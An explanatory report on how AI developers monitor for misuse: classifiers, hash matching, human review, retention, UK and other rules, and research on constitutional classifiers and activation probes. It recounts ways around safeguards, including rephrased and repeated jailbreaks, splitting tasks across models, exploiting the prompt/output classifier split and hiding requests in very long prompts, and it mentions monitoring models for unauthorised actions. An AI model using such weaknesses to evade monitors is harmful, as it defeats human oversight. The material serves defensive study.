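# Monitoring AI Use for Misuse: Flagging, Human Review, Privacy and Locally Run Models

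## Where a developer can watch for misuse

Companies that offer AI models over the internet can read what their users type and what the models answer. Misuse monitoring means using that access to find and stop people who use a model for harmful or illegal purposes. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Microsoft (which sells access to AI models through its Azure cloud service) all do this. Software scans conversations and flags those that look dangerous. Employees then read some of the flagged conversations and decide what to do about the user. In a few cases, they report the user to the police. The UK government recommended most of these measures in 2023, in a list of safety processes for developers of the most capable models.

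What the user sends is the prompt, and what the model sends back is the output. Misuse means deliberate use of a model to cause harm or break the law, so it leaves out a model's own errors. Developers watch for five main kinds:

- Weapons, biological ones above all. Three leading developers added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
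- Cyberattacks, such as writing malware or breaking into other people's systems.
- Fraud and covert propaganda. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose owners posed as a dating agency, as law firms and as US officials.
- Child sexual abuse material, which covers uploads of existing images as well as attempts to make a model produce new images or stories.
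- Planned violence, such as shootings, bombings and threats against particular people.

### The path of one request

When someone signs in to a chatbot, the developer can see the account and any record of earlier violations before it sees any text. It can also ask who the user is. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of help pages, lists identity verification and age assurance alongside a procedure for warnings and appeals. The developer can see less when the user comes through an app that another company has built on the model. The app sends its requests through the developer's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and all its users may arrive under the app's single account. Anthropic therefore invites app makers to attach an ID for each user, hashed (scrambled so that it does not show who the person is), which lets Anthropic trace a violation more precisely.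 It also advises them to require sign-up and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders.

The prompt then reaches the developer's servers. Most commercial systems process it there as unencrypted text, as de Mello Barreto noted in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, so the developer's software can read all of it. Next is the input check, in which a program called a classifier scores how likely the prompt's text or images are to belong to a forbidden category. A score above a set threshold triggers some response. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of harm. Anthropic also computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for uploaded images and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse images.

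If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can steer the model away from a harmful answer without ending the conversation. It does this by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message.

Next, the model processes the prompt. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, which is itself a safeguard. A developer that runs the model can also monitor it as it works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For its later model Astra, OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, mainly to catch the model taking unauthorised actions.

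The developer can then check the output, because a prompt that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer, for instance when a user has disguised the request. Microsoft evaluates both prompts and outputs in real time on Azure and filters them using thresholds. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from answering at all. Once the reply reaches the user, the developer cannot take it back, and any later action can only affect what the user does next.

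The developer still has the stored record of prompts and outputs, and the length of time a provider keeps it is called retention. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends this even to business customers who had bought the service on the promise that Anthropic would store nothing, though Anthropic has since exempted some of them. While the record exists, software can re-examine it and compare it with others. Microsoft looks at how often and how severely a customer's prompts and outputs have triggered its classifiers. Anthropic uses software to summarize individual exchanges and then examines the summaries together, which can reveal an account whose requests look objectionable only in aggregate.

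Human reviewers check some of what the software flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its reviewers see the suspicious exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation, or find a violation. OpenAI can then warn the user or close the account, and it also looks for the user's other accounts and tries to prevent new ones. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports a milder measure, announced in November 2026, under which users who try to make ChatGPT produce child sexual abuse material would see a warning and lose access for 24 hours. Users can appeal against OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

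### Blocking and flagging

When a score passes its threshold, the system may stop the exchange without giving the user an answer (blocking) or mark it for later attention while the conversation carries on (flagging). A developer can use one score for both, with a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for flagging. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, written for the UK government, is an early account of this arrangement. It describes how rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff review edge cases and audit the automated systems.

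If the system blocks a request by mistake, an innocent user is refused an answer and notices immediately. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If the system instead flags the request by mistake, the user notices nothing, but a stranger may read the conversation. When a request is dangerous and the system flags it without blocking it, the user has the answer before any reviewer opens the file. A block prevents that, but it also shows a determined user where the limit is, and the user can rephrase the request.

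A check that runs during an exchange can block or flag it, but the check must be quick and use little compute because it runs on everything. Anthropic says its classifiers must handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Such a check also tends to have little context. A later check on stored records can't block the exchange it examines, though it can lead the developer to restrict the account. It can also run more slowly and compare one message with hundreds of others. That comparison can help in a case Anthropic describes, where a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, since each variation may look like a stray question on its own.

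### Why developers monitor models that already refuse

Much of this monitoring is necessary because training a model to refuse does not always work. Attackers have many techniques, called jailbreaks, for getting a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers and other participants from the public produced over 60,000 successful prompt injections, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. They also collected the attack success rates that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. These had fallen somewhat, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

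Newer models resist jailbreaks better, but persistent users may still get through. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, someone who made ten tries at Astra's rate would have a nearly 60% chance of getting past the model at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is not an estimate of how often Astra fails in practice, because real tries are not independent and a classifier may still stop a request that the model does not refuse. OpenAI also uses classifiers around the model and looks for abuse afterwards, which it calls offline detection.

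The second reason for monitoring would hold even if refusals never failed. A refusal ends one exchange, but the developer learns nothing about the person who made the request unless somebody looks at the rest of the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing a report is an ordinary task, but these reports led OpenAI to conclude that it was looking at a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's description of the case, but it is hard to see how the company could have found the operation from the refusal alone.

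De Mello Barreto concludes that developers should watch for the first successful misuse so that they can limit what the same person does next. Anthropic also uses harmful outputs found by its detection systems to adjust later training. But de Mello Barreto points out that a user who loses an account with one company can move to another company's model, or split the work across several models from the start so that no single developer sees enough of it to recognize the misuse. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers defeated several layers of safeguards by designing an attack for each.

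### Three ways a model reaches its users

All of the above assumes that the developer runs the model. But anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and change it.

In an API deployment, the developer keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and users send their requests there. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work the same way, except that users send requests through the developer's website or app. In both cases, the developer can check for misuse at every point on a request's path.

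Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many people instead use one through a company that runs it on its own servers and sells access. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a hosting arrangement in which a customer picks a model from a catalogue and Microsoft provides and manages the servers and the API. The host of an open-weight model can read the traffic, but the developer sees none of it unless the host passes something on. Even when a developer keeps its weights secret, another company may do the monitoring. When a business uses OpenAI's models through Azure, for example, Microsoft employees review the flagged material.

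In the third form, the model runs locally, on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop or a company's own servers. The user doesn't need an account with the developer, and prompts don't have to leave the machine. The user decides whether to install, keep or remove any checks on prompts and outputs.

### Who reads, and what happens when nobody can

Much of the disagreement over monitoring is about who gets to read private conversations. People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, and de Mello Barreto argues that these exchanges can directly expose intimate thoughts and relationships that bank records or location data only hint at. Wilkins, in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), reports that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas and Anthropic reported her. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third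 quarter of 2026, but Rijo, in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), points out that it gave no baseline, so the figure cannot show whether the company reports too many people or too few. In December 2026, 21 US prosecutors complained to the leading AI companies that many platforms "continually neglect to flag or terminate" conversations with clear warning signs, and asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*.

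Business customers have pushed for less data retention, and Anthropic and OpenAI have responded differently. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business, but said it could not otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since announced a system that lets the customer store the records and sends any flags to the customer's own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that no OpenAI employee will see their prompts, even when software flags them. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

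Under each of these arrangements, some software still examines the traffic, and someone can still cut off the account. A locally run system may have neither safeguard. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies might move their models onto users' devices, after which nobody could recover a conversation without getting hold of the device. Open-weight models already present this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The companies that trained the original models cannot see what people ask the copies to produce.

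## What the UK government's 2023 list of safety processes says

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked several leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. The UK was due to host governments and companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss the risks of the most capable models. The companies published their answers on 27 October. The same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out what such policies could contain.

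The government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It wrote mainly for the few organisations that develop them, but also for outsiders who want to judge those organisations' policies. Officials compiled the list, which they called a "potential menu", from practices that some companies already followed and proposals from academics and civil society. They warned that some of these might be technically infeasible or undesirable. The accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, repeats that the processes are not policy that anyone must enact, and says that frontier AI had no established best practices yet.

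### The nine processes

1. **Responsible capability scaling.** Assess a model's risks before building or releasing it, set risk thresholds in advance, and prepare to pause if a model reaches one without the agreed protections.
2. **Model evaluations and red teaming.** Test models for dangerous capabilities, have people attack them as an adversary would, and let independent evaluators do the same.
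3. **Model reporting and information sharing.** Tell governments, other developers, users and the public about models, risks and incidents, with the detail that suits each audience.
4. **Security controls including securing model weights.** Protect models and the systems around them from theft and leaks.
5. **Reporting structure for vulnerabilities.** Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws such as jailbreaks.
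6. **Identifiers of AI-generated material.** Develop watermarks and other ways to show that AI produced or altered something.
7. **Prioritising research on risks posed by AI.** Study the risks, work with outside researchers, and build tools to defend against them.
8. **Preventing and monitoring model misuse.** Detect and respond to harmful use after release, and make it harder in the first place.
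9. **Data input controls and audits.** Check training data and remove material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities.

The second to seventh processes matched voluntary commitments that leading companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The government added the last two, on misuse and on training data, because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had promised. Some companies already monitored their users by then, but the government did not count monitoring among their July commitments.

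### The advice on misuse

The eighth process consists of six practices, which the government limited to models that users access through an API. It did so because a developer that provides access this way can see how people use the model, adjust the safeguards, and update or withdraw the model later. A developer that releases the weights loses many of these options, although it can still try to enforce its licence.

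The first practice is to find out how people misuse models, including those of other companies. If criminals have started to use a competitor's model for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), a developer has reason to expect the same on its own service. The government suggests that developers also publish broad figures, such as how many users they have banned or how often their filters stop harmful prompts. Anthropic has since published some figures of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's grading of AI companies, lists Anthropic's figures on banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from law enforcement. It also describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of an industry body, the Frontier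 Model Forum, share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

The same practice includes advice on how long to keep logs. After a severe case of misuse, investigators may need logs from several months earlier to understand what caused it. But keeping logs for that long can harm privacy out of proportion to the benefit. The government tells developers to balance the two but doesn't suggest a period, so one company could keep logs for a month and another for a year, and both could claim to follow the advice.

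The government recommends using filters to check both prompts and outputs. It says developers should compare several kinds of filter, combine them if the combination works substantially better, and include examples of jailbreaks in the data they use to build them. Developers should also be careful about sharing the filters. For example, someone could train a more aggressive model by taking a classifier that scores how aggressive a text is and rewarding high scores instead of low ones.

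The third practice covers other ways to prevent harmful outputs. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples or feedback) to produce fewer of them, or give it standing instructions to ignore requests to cause harm. They can also use rejection sampling, in which the system generates several answers to one prompt, scores each for harm and shows the user only the least harmful. Each reply then takes several times as much computing, and the method helps only if at least one answer is acceptable. The government also notes that people who rate outputs during training may need support for their mental wellbeing.

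The government's most detailed advice is about individual users. If a filter blocks the same user several times in quick succession, the developer has some evidence that the user is attempting misuse or looking for a way around the filter. The developer can respond by warning the user, investigating further, limiting the number of requests, making the filters stricter or banning the user. But the government notes that people could trigger the same filters for good reasons, for example safety researchers testing a model or users struggling to find help with a subject like self-harm. It therefore asks developers to explain why they reduce access and to let users appeal. A user might also be able to avoid a restriction by supplying evidence that the work is legitimate.

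A banned user can often open another account. To prevent this, the government suggests "Know Your Customer" checks like those banks carry out, with stricter checks, such as identity verification, for heavy users and for access to more dangerous models or weaker safeguards. Some services, including permissive filters and models with a high potential for misuse, might be available only to verified users at established companies, non-profits and universities. The government acknowledges that registration reduces privacy and access. Favouring people at established institutions could also make it harder for an independent security researcher to get permissive access than for a university employee doing the same work.

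The government also says developers should decide in advance when to give information about a user to the authorities. It distinguishes between answering an official request for data and volunteering information, and thinks volunteering it may be appropriate when there is reason to believe a user is attempting to cause grave harm. It doesn't say how strong the evidence should be or whether the harm must be imminent. OpenAI's current test, an imminent and credible risk to others, is one way to answer both questions.

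The fifth practice is preparing for the worst cases. If misuse becomes severe or widespread, a developer may need to withdraw a model or return users to an earlier version without the same problem. The government suggests rehearsing these steps and deciding beforehand who can approve them, what kinds of misuse would justify them and how quickly they should happen. It also suggests warning customers that their model might be withdrawn or replaced, especially if people's safety depends on a system that uses it.

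### Checking whether the safeguards work

The sixth practice is to keep reassessing the other five. Developers should measure how often and how quickly monitoring detects misuse, using attacks by their own testers, known cases of real misuse and random audits of usage logs. The government expects a strong system to combine automated and human review. Software may miss intricate cases, while people cannot read everything, and human review can invade privacy. The government does not specify which cases a person should review or how much of a conversation they should see.

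The list also calls for developers to measure the safeguards' downsides for users. They could interview users about privacy and bias, or compare a model's abilities and user ratings with and without a safeguard. To reduce the downsides, they could explore "structured transparency", a family of methods for learning something from data without exposing all of it.

To check for false positives, the government suggests sampling blocked prompts and outputs to see how many were harmless. This is useful, but it does not by itself give the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that are blocked. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 out of a million prompts, and a sample indicates that three-quarters of the blocked prompts were harmless. Most of the blocks were mistakes, but if misuse is rare, the filter stopped fewer than one in a thousand harmless prompts (about 750 out of nearly a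 million). The sample gives the filter's precision, the share of blocks that were correct. To find the false positive rate, the developer also needs to know how many harmless prompts the system received.

Random audits of the logs can reveal misuse that the filter missed, which a sample of blocked material cannot. But they require someone to read unflagged conversations, nearly all of which will belong to innocent users. The government recommends both the audits and attention to privacy, and leaves developers to decide how to balance the two.

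### How the companies answered

The companies replied before this detailed advice came out. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) notes that the company had already given its answers in a letter of 5 October, three weeks earlier. The replies therefore address broad subject headings, and a company's silence on appeals, for example, is weak evidence that it had no appeals process. The UK Government's index of the replies lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (The press release counted six, leaving out Inflection.)

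In its one-paragraph answer on misuse, Anthropic described automated thresholds and human checks, which it still uses in some form. It also said that it kept metrics on users and customers who broke its rules, regularly audited its classifiers, and shared information with governments or other AI developers if it saw sufficiently concerning violations "occurring on other platforms". Read literally, that phrase covers misuse of other companies' services and leaves open when Anthropic would report its own users.

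Microsoft (2023) said in a footnote that its Azure OpenAI service stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, well short of the "several months" that the government thought a severe case might require. Approved customers could have abuse monitoring switched off if they met certain criteria and attested that they would restrict the service to specific uses. Microsoft also said that it had turned on its content safety system by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted. Meta had trained those models and released their weights, so this is an early example of a host adding safeguards to another company's model.

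OpenAI (2023) argued that no amount of testing before release could predict every way people would abuse a model, so the ability to detect unforeseen abuse quickly was a critical safeguard. It said it investigated abuse proactively and examined reports from outside, but it did not say how long it kept data or when a person would read a conversation.

Google DeepMind (2023) covered monitoring and vulnerability reporting under one heading. Elsewhere in its reply, it listed monitoring protocols among the measures that future frontier models may require. It was also exploring risk categories under which developers of riskier models might have to track where a model and its derivatives were in use, so that they could roll them back. This resembles the government's fifth practice.

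Under the heading on monitoring, Meta (2023) wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer about feedback. People using Meta's own AI products could report harmful answers from within the app, and human reviewers would check whether the answers broke Meta's policies. For Llama 2, Meta offered channels for reporting risky outputs and breaches of its usage policy, and it had little alternative because people ran the model on machines that Meta did not control. Meta could have monitored the assistants in its own apps, but its reply describes reviewing only the answers that users report, and a person who wants a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

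Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta gave no figures in their answers on misuse for how much misuse they caught or how many harmless conversations they flagged. The answers from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI show that some monitoring took place, but not how well it worked.

### From advice to promises and laws

The UK and South Korea jointly hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. THE Journal's *16 Companies Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists the companies that signed the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all seven that had replied to the UK. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that the signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company was to publish a policy explaining how it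 would do this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that by December 2025 four more companies had joined and twelve had published policies.

The Seoul commitments contain no specific promise to monitor prompts and outputs. They require a company to keep risks within its own thresholds but let it choose how, so a company has promised monitoring only if it has said so itself. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* includes such a promise in its entry on post-deployment monitoring, under which the company regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in response to how people use its models. When OpenAI signed at Seoul, it said the commitments aligned with steps it had already taken, which suggests that they required little new from it. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety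 Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI said it remained committed to its promises at both Bletchley and Seoul.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. But Anthropic tightened its monitoring in the same period by requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. A company loses far less by monitoring than by pausing while its competitors continue, so a promise to monitor may be easier to keep.

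The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how providers can comply. It lists monitoring and filtering prompts and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard, and providers that sign it also promise to keep gathering information about a model's risks after release. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may try to show that it has met its legal duty to reduce risk by other means. Monitoring individual conversations is therefore a suggested way to meet that duty, though a company that offers a powerful model through an API might find it hard to justify not doing so.

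California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require anyone to read prompts, but a developer that voluntarily includes monitoring in its published framework can face a penalty for failing to carry it out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Both laws address catastrophic harm, and neither sets general rules for detecting everyday fraud or harassment.

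Monitoring is still voluntary in the UK. The day before the 2023 list came out, the Prime Minister announced an AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which develop the sixth practice on the government's list. Under the principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them, collect evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and plan how to check them again after release. The principles cover account bans and identity checks as well as classifiers. Developers don't have to follow them, but one that does must decide what its monitoring has to achieve before testing it.

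## How classifiers flag prompts and outputs

Automatic checks on prompts and outputs range from looking up an image in a list to having a second language model read the conversation as it happens. OpenAI uses hash matching, blocklists (lists of items to block), classifiers and reasoning models. These tools differ greatly in what they cost to run and what they can recognise.

### Matching images against a list

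The simplest check is hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known child sexual abuse images. Child protection organisations build the databases of hashes from images that people have already identified as abuse material, so an AI company can recognise a known image without keeping a copy. Some hashes stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, so small changes don't prevent a match.

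A match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original. But a new image has no entry in the database, and an image generator can make one in seconds. To detect new images, a developer needs a classifier that scores the image itself.

In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said it used both methods on every image and video that people upload to its consumer services. The classifiers come from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child protection technology. When they flag a file, OpenAI temporarily removes it, and a human moderator reviews it because a classifier's score is only an estimate. If the moderator finds the file illegal, OpenAI deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the US. If the file is legal, OpenAI still checks whether it breaks the company's own rules.

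### Scoring text by category

Text classifiers work from a fixed set of categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI built for its early models. It scored every text on five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three categories for the most severe material (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). None of the eight covered hacking, fraud or weapons, so the classifier was not designed to detect most of what developers now call misuse.

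The classifier learned from examples that people had labelled. OpenAI gave the labellers detailed instructions because many cases are borderline. For instance, a derogatory stereotype counted as hateful, but quoting one to comment on it did not. The company met regularly to discuss cases where its auditors disagreed with the labellers, and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

Nearly all texts are harmless, so a labeller who marked everything harmless would agree with an auditor on almost every text in a random sample. To check the labels, OpenAI instead audited ten texts per category that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%. It also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Labels that a model disagreed with might be wrong, so auditors checked a sample of them. If more than 30% of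 the sample were mistaken, OpenAI had the whole batch labelled again.

OpenAI also struggled to find enough harmful examples. Only 0.04% of the user prompts it sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used the current version of the classifier to choose what people should label next. It took some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In a test of this method, about 40% of the chosen texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. For the rarest categories, OpenAI also had its GPT-3 model write examples.

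After training, the classifier gives each text a number between 0 and 1 for each category. A high number means the text resembles texts that people labelled as violations. It does not measure how severe the text is or what the user intends, and a score of 0.8 does not guarantee an 80% chance that a human would agree. The resemblance can also be superficial. An early version scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by adding 69,000 artificial examples, including pairs that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object. Only about 5% of their training texts were in languages other than English, and they had not yet tested the classifier rigorously on those languages because the vast majority of OpenAI's traffic was in English.

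The classifier flags text whose score is above a set threshold. Suppose it gives one real threat a score of 0.9, another real threat 0.6, and a line from a crime novel 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the first threat, while a threshold of 0.5 flags both threats and the line from the novel. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, but also causes more false alarms.

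Precision and recall vary with the threshold, so researchers often plot one against the other across thresholds and measure the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. On OpenAI's public test set, Markov and colleagues' model scored 0.97 for sexual content but only 0.61 for extremely graphic violence. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a successor that scored 42% better on this measure in an internal test with text and images, and improved in 98% of the languages tested. The 42% figure alone does not show how many violations the new model still misses.

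### Classifiers that learn from written rules

Labelling real traffic is a poor way to build a classifier for chemical or biological weapons because real examples are scarce and few people are qualified to judge them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic instead started from a "constitution", a set of written rules listing what the classifier should allow and block. In their chemical weapons example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but block helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. They found the list of allowed subjects essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

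Anthropic then used a language model without refusal training to write prompts on every subject in the rules, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software produced more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and disguising them as jailbreakers do. Another model generated further attacks. Anthropic added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, and used the whole set to fine-tune language models into two classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for examples from real users.

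The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because chatbots show their answers word by word. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far:

p(harmful | t₁, t₂, … tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the first k tokens of the answer. If the estimate exceeds the threshold at any point, the system stops the answer, though the user may already have seen the beginning. Anthropic trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as possible by giving it the label of the whole answer at every token. Over the course of training, Anthropic also shifts from grading each estimate separately to grading the highest estimate so far. This matches actual use, where a single high estimate ends the answer.

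Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. The attackers had to find a single method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. A language model graded the answers for detail, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

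The classifiers stopped most of the harmful answers that refusal training missed. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a version of Claude with refusal training but no classifiers gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one reported attack seem at first to have beaten the system completely. Protection therefore also depends on how quickly the software stops an answer once a classifier flags it.

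The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more lenient version on a smaller model. Its rules covered only chemical weapons, and its list of allowed subjects was much longer. This version refused over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, while an unprotected model refused 14%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

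The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, but the low refusal rate comes from the later version, which Anthropic tested with software. That rate represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose by more.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing at Anthropic had found ways around this design. Attackers benefited from the separation between the two classifiers, because the output classifier did not receive the prompt, and an answer can look harmless to a reader who does not know the question.

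Anthropic replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes the answer. The company again paid people to attack both designs, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate per query was less than half the older design's, though a rate based on two cases is very uncertain. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computing power than the pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

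### Reading the model's internal signals

A classifier like this is a language model that reads everything the main model reads and writes, which mostly repeats work the main model has already done. At each of its layers, the main model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These carry information about what the text means, and a developer that runs the model has them without any extra computation. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input.

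The simplest type is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the activations for a token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. A standard formula then converts the score into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe using every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

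A probe that scores an answer as it is being written can learn to treat harmless text as harmful if training gives every token the label of the whole conversation. For example, two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. The probe would then learn that the shared paragraph is harmful half the time. To avoid this, Anthropic gives most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe is penalized little for scoring the opening as harmless. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag by itself.

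On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the resulting probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes worked fairly well on short prompts, but the standard designs failed on very long ones. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. When the researchers hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code, a linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of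 them.

A hypothetical example shows how averaging can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. A prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the probe flags it if the average score is above zero. The harmful request takes up 50 tokens, each with a score of 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. A more advanced probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88% of the long attacks. It also has to divide its weight among all the tokens, so a short request can have too little effect on the score.

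To solve this, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected looks for the worst passage instead of averaging the whole prompt. It slides a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. In the example above, the windows inside the request would score 10, however much code surrounded them. The probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Google also tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests its own programs, which found a design that performed about as well overall.

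Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of windows and each is another chance for harmless text to score high by accident. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The probe they selected flagged 1.2% of them. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of the attacks and flagging 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fitted into the memory of Google's chips.

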